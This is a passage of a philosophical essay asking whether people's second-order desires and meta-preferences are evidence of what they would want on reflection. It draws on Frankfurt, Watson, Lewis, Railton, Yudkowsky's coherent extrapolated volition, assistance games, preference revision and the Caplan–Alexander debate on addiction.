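# Second-Order Desires and Meta-Preferences as Evidence of What People Want on Reflection

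## Second-order desires, meta-preferences and what they could be evidence of

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Smokers who wish they did not crave cigarettes have one, and so do people who wish they liked opera. Philosophers took up the term in the 1970s, at first to explain what makes a will free. Welfare economists and designers of AI systems are also interested in second-order desires, because what people wish they wanted often differs from what they do.

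Suppose a person scrolls through a social media feed for two hours a day, says they want to scroll for one hour, and adds that they wish they didn't enjoy it so much. The two hours are behaviour, and economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. The wish to scroll for one hour is a stated preference, the kind a person reports when asked. It is also a first-order preference, since it concerns time spent on a feed. Only the wish to enjoy the feed less is about the person's own wants. A person can have the first wish without the second. For example, someone could want to scroll for one hour purely because they have an exam on Friday, with no complaint about their taste for the feed.

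A person's reflective preference is what they would want after informed, unpressured thought. The scroller's wish seems to be evidence of that preference, but how strong the evidence is depends on what kind of thing the wish is. The philosophical literature is more careful about this question than everyday talk is.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Most of the vocabulary comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). On his account, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act, or would move them if they acted. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire.

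Frankfurt then distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move you to act. He imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The physician wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may prudently arrange things so that he can't. By contrast, someone who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, because they want a particular desire to be their will. They must already have some desire to concentrate, since nobody can coherently want a desire to prevail if they don't have it.

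The scroller's wish to enjoy the feed less is a second-order desire. They also have a second-order volition if they want their desire to stop after an hour to determine what they do at nine in the evening. Saying "I wish I didn't enjoy it so much" doesn't establish this, because a person can say it and, like the physician, want no change in what they do.

Frankfurt explains the rest of his theory through three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and his second-order volition is to act on the desire to refrain. The wanton addict has the same craving and perhaps the same conflict, but no view about which desire should move him to act. A wanton is any agent without second-order volitions. Frankfurt includes all animals and very young children, and he allows that a wanton may reason well about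 how to get what he wants. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to renew it.

All three addicts take the drug, so an observer who only counted doses could not tell them apart. The basic reason to care about second-order desires as evidence is that they distinguish cases that look the same from outside. The scroller differs from the unwilling addict, however, because Frankfurt stipulates that his addicts cannot resist, while the scroller can put the phone down. We therefore cannot infer from the wish alone that the scroller would stop if they could.

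### Preferences among preferences

Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences*, in The Journal of Philosophy (1974), moved the idea into decision theory, where the basic notion is a comparison between two things. Jeffrey let the things compared be preferences themselves. Write 2 ≻ 1 for "prefers two hours to one". If we take the scroller's behaviour at face value, their state is

2 ≻ 1, together with (1 ≻ 2) ≻ (2 ≻ 1).

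The person prefers two hours but would prefer to be someone who preferred one hour. These are rankings of different things, so the notation can represent both without contradiction, but it doesn't show how strongly the person feels about either.

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) attacks economists' habit of describing a person by a single all-purpose ordering of outcomes. Sen proposed that people also rank whole orderings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post about the essay, gives the example of a person who wishes they liked vegetarian food more. This person prefers an ordering that puts the vegetarian dish above the lamb to one that puts the lamb first. A complete ranking of orderings quickly becomes unmanageable, since even three dishes allow six orderings, which can be ranked in 720 ways. People can report at best a few fragments of such a ranking.

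Sen wanted the rankings of rankings to express moral judgments. For Frankfurt, a second-order volition need not involve any moral stance, so the scroller may simply find their taste for the feed boring.

*Amartya Sen's commitments* also complicates the contrast between what people do and what they wish by pointing out that wishes can shape choices. Someone who likes lamb better may still order the vegetarian dish because they prefer to be a person who orders it. Similarly, the scroller might have spent three hours instead of two without the wish to scroll less. Behaviour can therefore reflect second-order desires as well as first-order preferences. Sen held that evidence for such motives must include introspection and discussion, because observed choices alone cannot supply it.

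### What people report about their own wants

A meta-preference is any preference about one's own preferences. At least three kinds of statement express one, and a person can make any of them without making the others.

A person may want to want something. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them more, because he feels he is missing out on mushroom dishes. His wish comes from wanting to enjoy another food rather than from guilt.

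A person may also endorse or disown a desire they already have, as when the scroller says that the feed wastes their evenings. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value in the injury and can disown the urge for that reason alone, without trying to change his desires.

Finally, a person may have views on how to combine their preferences when they conflict, such as "go by what I asked for this morning, unless I've had a terrible day". *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes meta-preferences in roughly these terms, as preferences over which of a person's conflicting preferences should take priority, and how much may be given up for it. The paper adds a related category, preferences about how one's preferences change.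 The scroller might be glad to lose interest in the feed by taking up the piano, but resent an app that got the same result by quietly making the feed dull.

An observer who treats all of this as one signal will make mistakes. A scroller who says "It's a waste of my evenings" expresses disapproval without saying how much enjoyment they would give up to be rid of the habit. A rule about mornings and terrible days is much closer to an instruction, and a person can hold such a rule while being perfectly content with their taste for the feed.

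Ashton and Franklin sort the simpler attitudes into a two-by-two table, according to whether a person likes a thing and whether they like that fact about themselves. Their own examples are a film that someone enjoys while wishing they didn't, and exercise that someone dislikes while disliking that about themselves. With the other two cells filled in, the table looks like this:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
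|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that attitude** | Righteous pleasure: enjoys long novels and is glad of it | Righteous hatred: can't stand gossip and is glad of it |
| **Dislikes having that attitude** | Guilty pleasure: enjoys the feed and wishes otherwise | Guilty hatred: dislikes exercise and is sorry about it |

The top row is also evidence, though the guilty pleasure gets most of the attention. A researcher who asks people only about their regrets will miss that evidence.

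People can dislike one of their preferences without wanting to lose it. Ashton and Franklin distinguish disliking a current preference from wanting to have different preferences in future, which they call a conative preference. The difference is large in practice, though they remark that it seems slight. Of two people who dislike their taste for scrolling a feed, one may want to lose it while the other considers it a vice but intends to keep it. A service that made the feed less enjoyable would help the first and annoy the second, yet both say "I wish I didn't enjoy this so much". Telling them apart requires a further question, such as whether they would give up the taste if they could do so without effort or sacrifice.

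### Evidence of a reflective preference, or the thing itself

Suppose the scroller does want the taste gone. We can connect this wish with what they would want on reflection in two very different ways.

According to the constitutive claim, what a person wants to want, once they have settled it without inner conflict, is what they want on reflection. This second-order desire can't be mistaken, because it settles the matter as a ballot count settles who won an election. According to the evidential claim, what the person wants on reflection is a separate fact about what they would want after informed and unpressured thought. The second-order desire is evidence of that fact, but it can be wrong, just as an opinion poll can be wrong about who will win.

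Let W be the wish, R₁ the hypothesis that the scroller would want one hour on reflection, and R₂ the hypothesis that they would want two. The wish supports R₁ over R₂ only if P(W | R₁) is greater than P(W | R₂), and the ratio of the two measures how strong that support is. If nearly everybody says this sort of thing about their phone, including people who would settle on two hours after thinking it over, then the ratio is close to one and the wish is almost no evidence for R₁ over R₂, even if it is sincere.

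The two claims have different implications when people change their minds. Suppose the scroller cuts down to an hour for a month. Without being lectured, they notice that they had spent most of the second hour keeping up with friends abroad, and conclude that two hours was fine. On the evidential claim, the original wish was misleading evidence all along, and anyone who helped them cut down in the first week was relying on it. On the constitutive claim, the wish was right at the time, so the helper was acting on what the scroller then wanted on reflection, and the scroller has since formed a new reflective preference.

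Frankfurt's account supports the constitutive claim less than it may seem to. He holds that the unwilling addict, by forming a second-order volition, makes one of his desires more truly his own, but this is a thesis about which desires a person identifies with. He also says that people can be as ambivalent and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about their first-order ones, and that they may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. A capricious volition can hardly be the same thing as the result of informed thought. Defenders of the authority of higher-order desires therefore need an argument beyond Frankfurt's definitions.

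Ashton and Franklin give a reason to take meta-preferences seriously that better fits the claim that they are evidence of what people want on reflection. They say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant across the road may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. They cite philosophical work for this rather than measurements. Stability would also be weaker support than it sounds, because a stable meta-preference could still be wrong about what the person wants on reflection, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read two kilos heavy.

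There is also a mixed position. Accounts of idealised preferences usually ask what a person would want with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that favouring these conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences show in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they might reject cool reflection as the test. If that is right, a person's meta-preferences help determine what counts as reflection for them, even if any particular wish is only evidence of what they would want on reflection.

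### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a machine helps a person whose reward function it must infer from what the person does and says. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a; θ), where s is the state of the world, a denotes both players' actions, and θ is a parameter representing what the person wants. In the standard model the person knows θ, while the machine starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by observing the person. To update, the machine needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on θ. Inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for estimating a reward function from behaviour, assumes that the person is rational or noisily rational, as Franklin and colleagues note. If the person knows θ and acts this way, two hours of scrolling is good evidence that θ favours two hours, but it is unclear why they would wish to want something else. The wish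 is no longer puzzling if θ represents the person's reflective preference, but then the model can no longer assume that the person knows θ, because they have not done the reflecting yet. Their two hours of scrolling, their "one hour" and their wish become three imperfect signals of θ, which neither player observes, and the model does not specify how reliable each signal is.

### Five views and three questions of fact

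There are five main views on how to weigh what the scroller says against what the scroller does:

1. Endorsement outranks behaviour. If the scroller, on considering it, disowns the second hour, then one hour is what they want.
2. Behaviour shows the preference, and the wish to want otherwise does not. The scroller wants two hours and also likes to complain about it.
3. Behaviour and second-order statements are both fallible evidence, so an observer should combine them according to how reliable each one is.
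4. People's own meta-preferences should set the weights. The observer should find out how the scroller thinks the conflict ought to come out, and go by that.
5. Asking creates the preference it reports. The scroller had no settled attitude to their own enjoyment until somebody raised the matter.

The disagreement between these views is partly philosophical, but much of it depends on facts about people. One is whether people act on what they want to want when they can bind themselves, for instance with a timer that locks the app after an hour. If hardly anyone uses the lock when it is free and easy to set, the second view looks better. Another is whether people later judge themselves better off when a system follows their stated ideals instead of their clicks. If they do, the ideals are harder to dismiss as talk. It also matters whether second-order desires are a person's own values or social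 norms they have absorbed. Someone who wishes they scrolled less only because everyone around them treats scrolling as shameful might drop the wish once the pressure lifted.

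## The view that endorsement outranks behaviour

On this view, what a person endorses after considering it settles what they want on reflection, even if they go on doing something else. If someone scrolls through a feed for two hours and doesn't endorse the second hour, a defender of the view attributes that hour to habit, boredom or the design of the feed.

The case for the view starts from an ability that is probably unique to humans. Frankfurt (2005), in lectures given in 2004, calls it self-objectification. People can feel an urge, observe themselves feeling it, and then approve or disapprove of what they observe. The scroller's disapproval is therefore a response to the two hours, and an economist who cites the two hours as evidence against it tells the scroller nothing new. Endorsement also involves at least some thought, whereas a person can scroll for two hours without any.

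The most persuasive argument for this view is that people should choose between their own conflicting desires. Someone has to choose, and an app designer who goes by clicks makes the choice for the user. That looks presumptuous if the user has already considered the matter and chosen the other desire. However, the argument assumes that a wish about one's own desires amounts to a decision between them, which the view's best-known critic denied.

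### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's replies

In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt tried to explain why some desires are more truly a person's own than others. On his account, people identify with a desire when they have a second-order volition in its favour. Ordinary people may not use this test, since experiments described on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggest that they tend to assign good desires to a person's true self even when the person rejects them.

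In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a second-order volition should have any special standing. It is itself a desire, so it only adds to the number of desires in conflict. Suppose the scroller wants to lose the desire to scroll, but also wants to remain an easy-going person who doesn't police their evenings. These second-order desires conflict, and the scroller may not care which one wins. The scroller would then be a wanton about their second-order desires, just as Frankfurt's wanton addict is about his craving. A third-order desire could favour one side, but the same question arises about that desire and about any higher-order desire that supports it.

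Frankfurt anticipated the regress and argued in 1971 that a person can end it by identifying decisively with a first-order desire, because a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since refusing to consider further questions doesn't explain why the desire a person stopped at represents them. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later called his notion of decisive commitment "terribly obscure" and accepted that he had not shown why stopping wasn't arbitrary.

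His second reply, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1988), uses an example from arithmetic. As course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise it, someone checks a sum repeatedly and at some point settles decisively on an answer. Stopping would be arbitrary if they were just bored, but not if they were confident that more checking would give the same total. Similarly, the scroller can stop asking whether they really want to want one hour once they are confident that further thought would not change their mind.

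I think this is a good answer to the regress, but it has a price for anyone who says that endorsement settles the matter.

The scroller is confidently predicting where more thinking would lead, and that prediction could be wrong, just as people can be confident in a sum they have added up incorrectly. If a commitment has authority because further reflection would confirm it, then it is evidence of what further reflection would show, which is the evidential claim.

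Frankfurt's third reply adds a condition of satisfaction. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains it, a desire is a person's own if they want it to lead all the way to action and are satisfied with wanting this, meaning they have no even higher-order aversion to it. Someone who is undivided in this way is wholehearted. The condition stops the regress because satisfaction is the absence of an objection and so needs no further desire to support it.

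Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction is less successful against Watson's question about authority. People can lack an objection because they are tired or because none has occurred to them. Frankfurt excludes such cases by requiring the satisfaction to arise from a person's understanding of their own condition, but then the understanding seems to be what matters. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends him by arguing that critics who look for normative foundations often miss his aim of explaining how people avoid being passive about what they care about. That is a fair defence of a theory of autonomy, but an observer trying to work out what someone would want on reflection needs to know more than that the person isn't passive.

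Requiring wholeheartedness also limits how many people the view covers. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that a severe enough conflict among second-order desires leaves a person a "helpless bystander to the forces that move him". Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, gives the example of someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Endorsement cannot settle what such a person wants, because their endorsements conflict. Frankfurt regards wholeheartedness as an ideal, so he could advise them to resolve the conflict. But Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being, and if so, some people have good reason to stay divided.

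Watson thought that any authority a second-order volition has comes from a first-order judgment about what is worth doing. In his view, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, without thinking about their desires. If the scroller judges that the second hour isn't worth a lost evening, that judgment is a reason to stop and equally a reason to want the desire to stop to win. The second-order volition is then a by-product of the judgment. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. People can reject some of their values only by relying on others, so they can't step back from all of them at once, which gives the questioning a place to stop.

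Watson's objection therefore defeats the claim that a desire gains authority by being about another desire, but it is compatible with a version of the view on which considered judgments of worth outrank behaviour. The scroller's remark "The second hour isn't worth it" is such a judgment, while "I wish I didn't enjoy it so much" may or may not express one.

Even the revised version has trouble accounting for what people do for fun. According to the MIT notes, Watson later acknowledged that people can freely do something they don't think best, because it is thrilling or they love doing it. If the scroller can judge that reading would be a better use of the evening and still freely choose the feed, with no regret the next day, their judgment of what is best doesn't settle what they want. The timing of the judgment matters too. In *Free Agency*, Watson describes desires that affect a person's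 evaluations only while the desire lasts, so a scroller may sincerely call the feed worthwhile at nine in the evening and at no other time.

### What an informed self would want

David Lewis gave authority to the second-order desires that people would have in better conditions. *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), first published in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it, and the ideal condition to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. The scroller would have to vividly imagine living with one hour of scrolling, including the dull evenings, and living with two. If they then wanted to want one hour, that would be what they value.

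This gives Lewis a short answer to Watson. If valuing just is desiring to desire, nobody needs to explain why second-order desires have a special connection with a person's values. But the definition seems to cover Frankfurt's physician, who desires to desire a drug but doesn't value taking it. A defender could exclude him by counting only people who want the desire for its own sake. But then we have to know why a person wants a desire before we can tell whether the want has authority, and Watson would say that the authority came from those reasons all along.

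Lewis can also stop the regress, since on his definition a third-order desire is only a wish to value something. Suppose a man from a strict family wants not to enjoy dancing, and wishes he could shake off that want. He values abstaining and wishes he didn't. This describes him well, but it doesn't tell us which attitude would survive reflection. To find that out, he would have to imagine life with and without dancing and see what he then wanted to want. This imaginative acquaintance would settle the question, and the number of orders would have little bearing on it.

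Peter Railton's 1986 version separates the person who reflects from the person who benefits. It defines an individual's good as what he would want himself to want if he contemplated his present situation while fully and vividly informed and free of errors in thinking. Murphy (1999) quotes this definition alongside others that tie a person's good to informed desires, and points out that only Railton's involves second-order desires.

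The extra order is there because what a fully informed person wants may differ from what they would want their less informed self to want. Somebody who knew everything would know how every novel ends, and might have no desire to read one. Novels could still be good for the rest of us, because that person could want their ignorant self to want to read them. Similarly, a fully informed scroller would know how past attempts to cut down had gone, and might want their actual self to aim for ninety minutes.

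Railton's account gives less support to actual endorsement than its wording suggests. The second-order desire belongs to the informed self, and the actual person need not share it. If someone scrolls happily and has never wished otherwise, their informed self might still want them to have less desire to scroll. The informed self can therefore overrule what a person endorses as well as what they do.

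Eliezer Yudkowsky used people's wishes about themselves differently in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The clause about knowing more covers simple mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who picks box A because they think it contains a diamond that is really in box B in a sense wants box B. The clause about the people we wished we were covers cases without a factual mistake, such as the scroller who knows how long they spend on the feed and still wishes they were different.

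Here we first change the person as they wish, then consult the changed person's preferences. We imagine a scroller without the taste for the feed and ask how much time this person would want to spend on it, which could be one hour, ten minutes or none. The answer may also depend on the order in which we make the changes. If the scroller first learns that the second hour mostly goes on friends abroad, they conclude, as in the earlier example, that two hours is fine, so they no longer wish to lose the taste and it stays. If we remove the taste first, the changed person might learn the same fact and decide to write to the friends instead. Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation should itself proceed as we wish it to, so people's wishes would also have to settle the order, and it is unclear whether many people have wishes about that.

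Lewis, Railton and Yudkowsky all make idealised attitudes part of what a person wants on reflection or what is good for them. None of them gives the same authority to the wish a person reports today. Lewis explicitly denies that his theory makes whatever we think about values automatically true. The best-developed theories in this family therefore support the constitutive claim only for wishes formed in ideal conditions. For an actual wish, they support the evidential claim, and the wish is stronger evidence the more likely it is to survive better information and more vivid imagination.

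### Lexical priority and additional force

Defenders of endorsement also have to explain how far it outranks behaviour. The strong version is lexical priority, on which endorsement always wins and first-order preferences matter only when the person neither approves nor disapproves. The weaker version gives endorsed desires some additional force. We can write it as a score,

score(x) = u(x) + k · e(x),

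where u(x) is how strongly the person wants x, e(x) is how much they approve of wanting it (negative if they disapprove), and k is the extra weight on approval.

Suppose the scroller's desire for the second hour has strength 10 and their disapproval is a mild −1. With k = 3 the score is 10 − 3 = 7, so the second hour counts in the scroller's favour. If the disapproval were −5, the score would be 10 − 15 = −5 and the scroller should skip the hour. Under lexical priority, even the mild disapproval would rule out the hour, and it would do so even if the desire had strength 1,000.

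The best argument for lexical priority comes from addiction. For any fixed k, a strong enough craving outweighs the unwilling addict's disapproval, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the drug on reflection merely because the craving has become stronger. However, Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. He argues that genuine attraction is what matters for well-being. An addict may be powerfully disposed to take the drug while feeling little attraction to it, and in that case we can discount the craving without appealing to second-order desires.

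Heathwood's distinction also separates people whom lexical priority treats alike. One person scrolls through the feed in a bored daze, while another is delighted by it and only a little ashamed. Both disown the second hour of scrolling, so lexical priority implies that neither wants it. That is much harder to believe of the delighted scroller, which makes lexical priority implausible as a general rule.

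Additional force is more plausible but harder to apply, because somebody has to choose k. Stuart Armstrong's models let people's own meta-preferences adjust the weights. It is also unclear what e should measure. One person may desperately want to become slightly fond of opera, while another idly wishes for a consuming passion for it. The first person's second-order desire is stronger, but the first-order desire it aims at is weaker.

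An observer could also count the same wish twice, because the wish to scroll less may already have influenced the two hours we observe. Treating those two hours as pure first-order preference and then adding weight for the wish gives the wish too much weight.

Both versions require inferring what to do from a wish about preferences, and sometimes that inference fails. The researcher who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them would not want a host to serve him mushrooms tonight. His wish is a reason to try to acquire the taste, but until he does, he would dislike the meal. The inference works better for the scroller, because they can scroll less tonight without first losing the taste for the feed.

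### Revising a ranking

Suppose we accept lexical priority anyway, and consider a case in which the step from wish to action is unproblematic. Someone ranks three ways of spending an evening, with scrolling above reading and reading above walking. On reflection, they would prefer to prefer walking to scrolling. If the second-order preference always wins, walking must go above scrolling in the revised ranking. But we can't simply add this to what is already there:

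scrolling ≻ reading ≻ walking ≻ scrolling.

These preferences form a cycle. Whichever activity the person picks, they prefer another one to it, so they can't use the list to decide what to do. They have to give up at least one of the original comparisons.

In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) study how to revise a preference ranking when a new preference conflicts with it, and they list conflicts between first-order and second-order preferences as examples. AGM stands for Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose 1985 work on belief revision deals with how to accept new information that contradicts existing beliefs, restore consistency, and give up no more than necessary. Haret and Wallner apply this approach to rankings and assume that the new preference must be accepted, so their method builds in the priority that defenders of endorsement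 want.

In our example the person explicitly made two comparisons, scrolling over reading and reading over walking. That scrolling beats walking merely followed from these. Once we put walking above scrolling, there are three ways to proceed:

- Keep reading over walking and drop scrolling over reading. The new ranking is reading, walking, scrolling.
- Keep scrolling over reading and drop reading over walking. The new ranking is walking, scrolling, reading.
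- Drop both. Walking is above scrolling, and reading has no place in the order.

On an ordinary evening, the first result implies that the person should read, although their second-order preference didn't mention reading, and the second implies that they should walk. If it is too wet to walk, the first ranking puts the book above the feed and the second does the reverse.

Haret and Wallner choose between the results by ranking the original comparisons themselves. The method starts with the new preference and adds every old comparison that is not part of the conflict. It then tries the disputed comparisons from best to worst, adding each one unless it would create a cycle. If the person is more attached to "scrolling over reading" than to "reading over walking", the method adds the first and leaves out the second, which would complete the cycle. The result is walking, scrolling, reading. If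 the two comparisons rank equally, the method tries them together and drops both, because together they create a cycle. A fourth activity at the bottom of the list, such as ironing, would stay there in both cases, because the new preference doesn't affect it.

Haret and Wallner also prove the converse, that any method of revision satisfying their full set of postulates behaves as if a ranking of comparisons guided it. They claim only to show how to make the choice coherently, not which choice is right. Their idea of ranking comparisons is similar to Sen's proposal that people rank whole orderings.

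Could additional force avoid the problem, since it uses strengths as well as an order? Suppose the original strengths are 10 for scrolling, 7 for reading and 4 for walking. We need to move walking above scrolling, and an adjustment of 7 points is enough to do it. But we can add the points to walking, take them from scrolling, or split them:

| Adjustment | Scrolling | Reading | Walking | New ranking |
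|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 4 | Scrolling, reading, walking |
| Add 7 to walking | 10 | 7 | 11 | Walking, scrolling, reading |
| Take 7 from scrolling | 3 | 7 | 4 | Reading, walking, scrolling |
| Half of each | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 | Walking, reading, scrolling |

The last row reverses the original order. Haret and Wallner's method rules this out because the reversal introduces comparisons found in neither the old ranking nor the new preference. The other two adjustments reproduce the earlier rival rankings, which correspond to two things the person might have meant, "I wish I were keener on walking" and "I wish I were less keen on the feed". Both are ways of wanting to prefer walking to scrolling, so an observer who knows only this second-order preference, and gives it absolute priority, still doesn't know whether to suggest a walk or a book.

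## The view that behaviour shows the preference and the wish to want otherwise does not

On this view, the scroller wants to spend two hours on the phone because they choose to, even though they could easily switch it off. Every evening they give up sleep, reading or company for the second hour. Saying "I wish I didn't enjoy it so much" requires no sacrifice and may win some sympathy. Holders of the view can accept that the wish is sincere and that the scroller would like to be a different sort of person, but still deny that this is a preference for putting the phone down tonight.

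The fullest debate about this view is between Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. They argued on and off from 2015 to 2023 about a paper Caplan published in 2006. Their stated disagreement is over whether conditions such as alcoholism are diseases, not what alcoholics would want on reflection, but both men have to explain why some people keep doing what they wish they didn't want to do.

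### Preferences, constraints and the gun

Consumer theory explains choices by constraints, which limit what a person can do, and preferences, which rank the options that remain. In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) follows the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz in arguing that most mental illnesses change only what a person wants, whereas flu and paralysis limit what a person can do. He describes alcoholism as an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety. Few people share or condone these preferences, but they are consistent, and economists don't usually call a consistent preference sick.

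Caplan proposes distinguishing "can't" from "won't" by changing the person's incentives. If the behaviour changes too, the person could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. He calls this the gun-to-the-head test, because most alcoholics would put down the glass at gunpoint, while a paralysed man still couldn't walk. He also cites evidence that milder incentives work. In some research, people buy noticeably less of a hard drug when its price rises, and in other research, a high percentage of heavy users stop abruptly for a moderate payment. If the behaviour doesn't change, Caplan thinks it is highly likely, though not certain, that the person can't do what is demanded.

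The paper also explains why people might express regret without meaning much by it. A drinker who openly put alcohol before family would face anger and perhaps legal trouble, and claiming to want to change is a good way to deflect both. In a 2020 reply to Alexander, Caplan added that this needn't be deliberate deception. People say they "can't" come to a party when they don't want to, and heavy drinkers may say "I have a disease" just as casually.

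This is a good reason to discount regret that takes little effort to express, but some people put great effort into acting on theirs. Alexander, in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, describes an alcoholic who goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after a terrible day, attempts suicide out of shame, and then returns to the meetings. If he only wanted to placate other people, he would not need to do nearly this much. Three years of meetings are also behaviour, so anyone who infers preferences from choices should count them as evidence that he wants to be sober. Caplan answered that remorse doesn't make a person sick, since Judas felt guilty and hanged himself and nobody infers that he was ill. Caplan may be right about sickness, but his answer assumes that the remorse is real.

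### Two buttons

In a 2019 post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan says that objections such as "nobody wants to be depressed" confuse preferences with meta-preferences. People with a gene for cilantro aversion didn't choose the gene, and they can eat the herb, but they strongly prefer not to. Similarly, he argues, alcoholics value heavy drinking above family harmony, though they may dislike having these priorities. He bets that many would press a button to eliminate the craving, but given the cravings they have, they prefer to keep drinking.

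We can write the attitudes of such an alcoholic as a single ranking of three situations:

no craving and sober ≻ craving and drinking ≻ craving and sober.

This is consistent, because the button would make the top situation available. Without it, the alcoholic has to choose between the other two, and drinks. Caplan is therefore right that the wish to lose the craving is not a preference for staying sober while the craving lasts. But the drinking is evidence only of how the alcoholic ranks the lower two situations. An alcoholic who puts "craving and drinking" at the top, like Frankfurt's willing addict, drinks just as much and would refuse the button. We can tell the two alcoholics apart only by offering them a button or asking them.

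Caplan's other button concerns homosexuality, which American psychiatrists classified as a mental disorder until 1973. He bets that most gay people in the intolerant world of 1960 would gladly have pressed a button to become straight, and he thinks many gay teenagers would still press it today to fit in. He insists that their sexuality was nonetheless a preference, and that being willing to press a hypothetical button doesn't make a preference a disorder.

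This case shows that we can't take such wishes at face value. Pressing the 1960 button would end a person's attraction to their own sex and also free them from other people's hostility. Someone who presses it prefers the two changes together to their present life, but may want only to escape the hostility. A reader called Alex argued in the comments that the same person would happily stay gay on an island where being gay was fine. Alex meant this as an objection to Caplan, but it supports Caplan's distrust of the wish. In 1960 most gay people would have pressed the button whether or not they would have wanted to be straight on reflection, so the wish is almost no evidence of what they wanted on reflection, just like a complaint that nearly everybody makes about their phone.

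Alcoholics sent to a similar island, where nobody minds drinking, would still have hangovers, a damaged liver and a craving that crowds out other things they care about. Some would throw the button into the sea and others would press it at once, so the case of 1960 leaves open how much a particular alcoholic's wish is worth. That depends on how much of the wish comes from social pressure, which is a question of fact. The island also can't remove every social consequence of drinking. A husband's distress at being neglected is different from a stranger's prejudice, and a drinker may want to spare him that distress for his own sake.

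Caplan needs the comparison only to show that wanting to be rid of a preference doesn't make it a disease, and it does show this. He adds that almost everyone wishes they were less lazy or more patient, and that this doesn't mean they are ill. But these wishes could still be evidence of what people would want on reflection. Caplan would need a separate argument to rule that out, and his strongest candidate, the claim that regret is convenient, applies much better to some people than to others.

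### Alexander's replies

Alexander's first reply was that the line between preference and constraint is blurred. In the 2015 essay, Alexander compares Alice, who has ADHD and depression, with Bob, an executive who has the flu. Both would like to work long hours and stay active, but both call in sick and lie in bed. Caplan's theory seems to attribute Alice's trouble to preferences and Bob's to constraints, though they behave the same way. Caplan replied that flu reduces ability as well as desire, and reported that he can bench-press less when ill.

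Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answered that nobody with the flu cares about their bench press. He also described having shingles without a visible rash, when he scratched himself constantly but would have sat on his hands at gunpoint. By Caplan's test, shingles had given him a new preference for scratching. Migraine would likewise be a preference for lying in dark rooms, since a sufferer could go to a loud party if their life depended on it. The shingles and migraine examples are the best in the exchange, because the test gives the wrong reason for the person's behaviour. The migraine sufferer has the ordinary preference for not being in pain, and lying in a dark room is now the only way to satisfy it.

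Alexander's 2023 essay *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* added cases in which a preference gradually becomes a constraint. He can run about 5 km before he stops. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another kilometre, and he manages it. Under further threats he reaches 7 km and then 7.1 km, but collapses before 7.2 km. The test implies that he merely preferred not to run 7.1 km but was truly unable to run 7.2 km, although the difficulty was of the same kind throughout. Caplan had already insisted in 2020 that the two categories "partition logical space", so that a person who does something either wanted to or had to. Both can be right, because every distance is either possible or impossible for a given runner, but the fact that he could run 7.1 km explains very little about why he usually stops at 5 km.

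A related problem is that willpower is limited. Putting down one glass at gunpoint is much easier than staying sober for ten years. KevinDC, a commenter on Caplan's 2019 Econlib post, pointed out that if Caplan ran a mile in eight minutes to save his children from torture, this wouldn't show he could keep up the pace for six hundred miles. KevinDC also appealed to ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited store. When another commenter objected that the research has a mixed replication record, KevinDC answered that the argument only requires willpower to be finite. That seems right. Kevin Corcoran, in a 2023 Econlib post, likewise criticised the gun test for assuming that whatever people can do under mortal threat they can do at all times throughout their lives.

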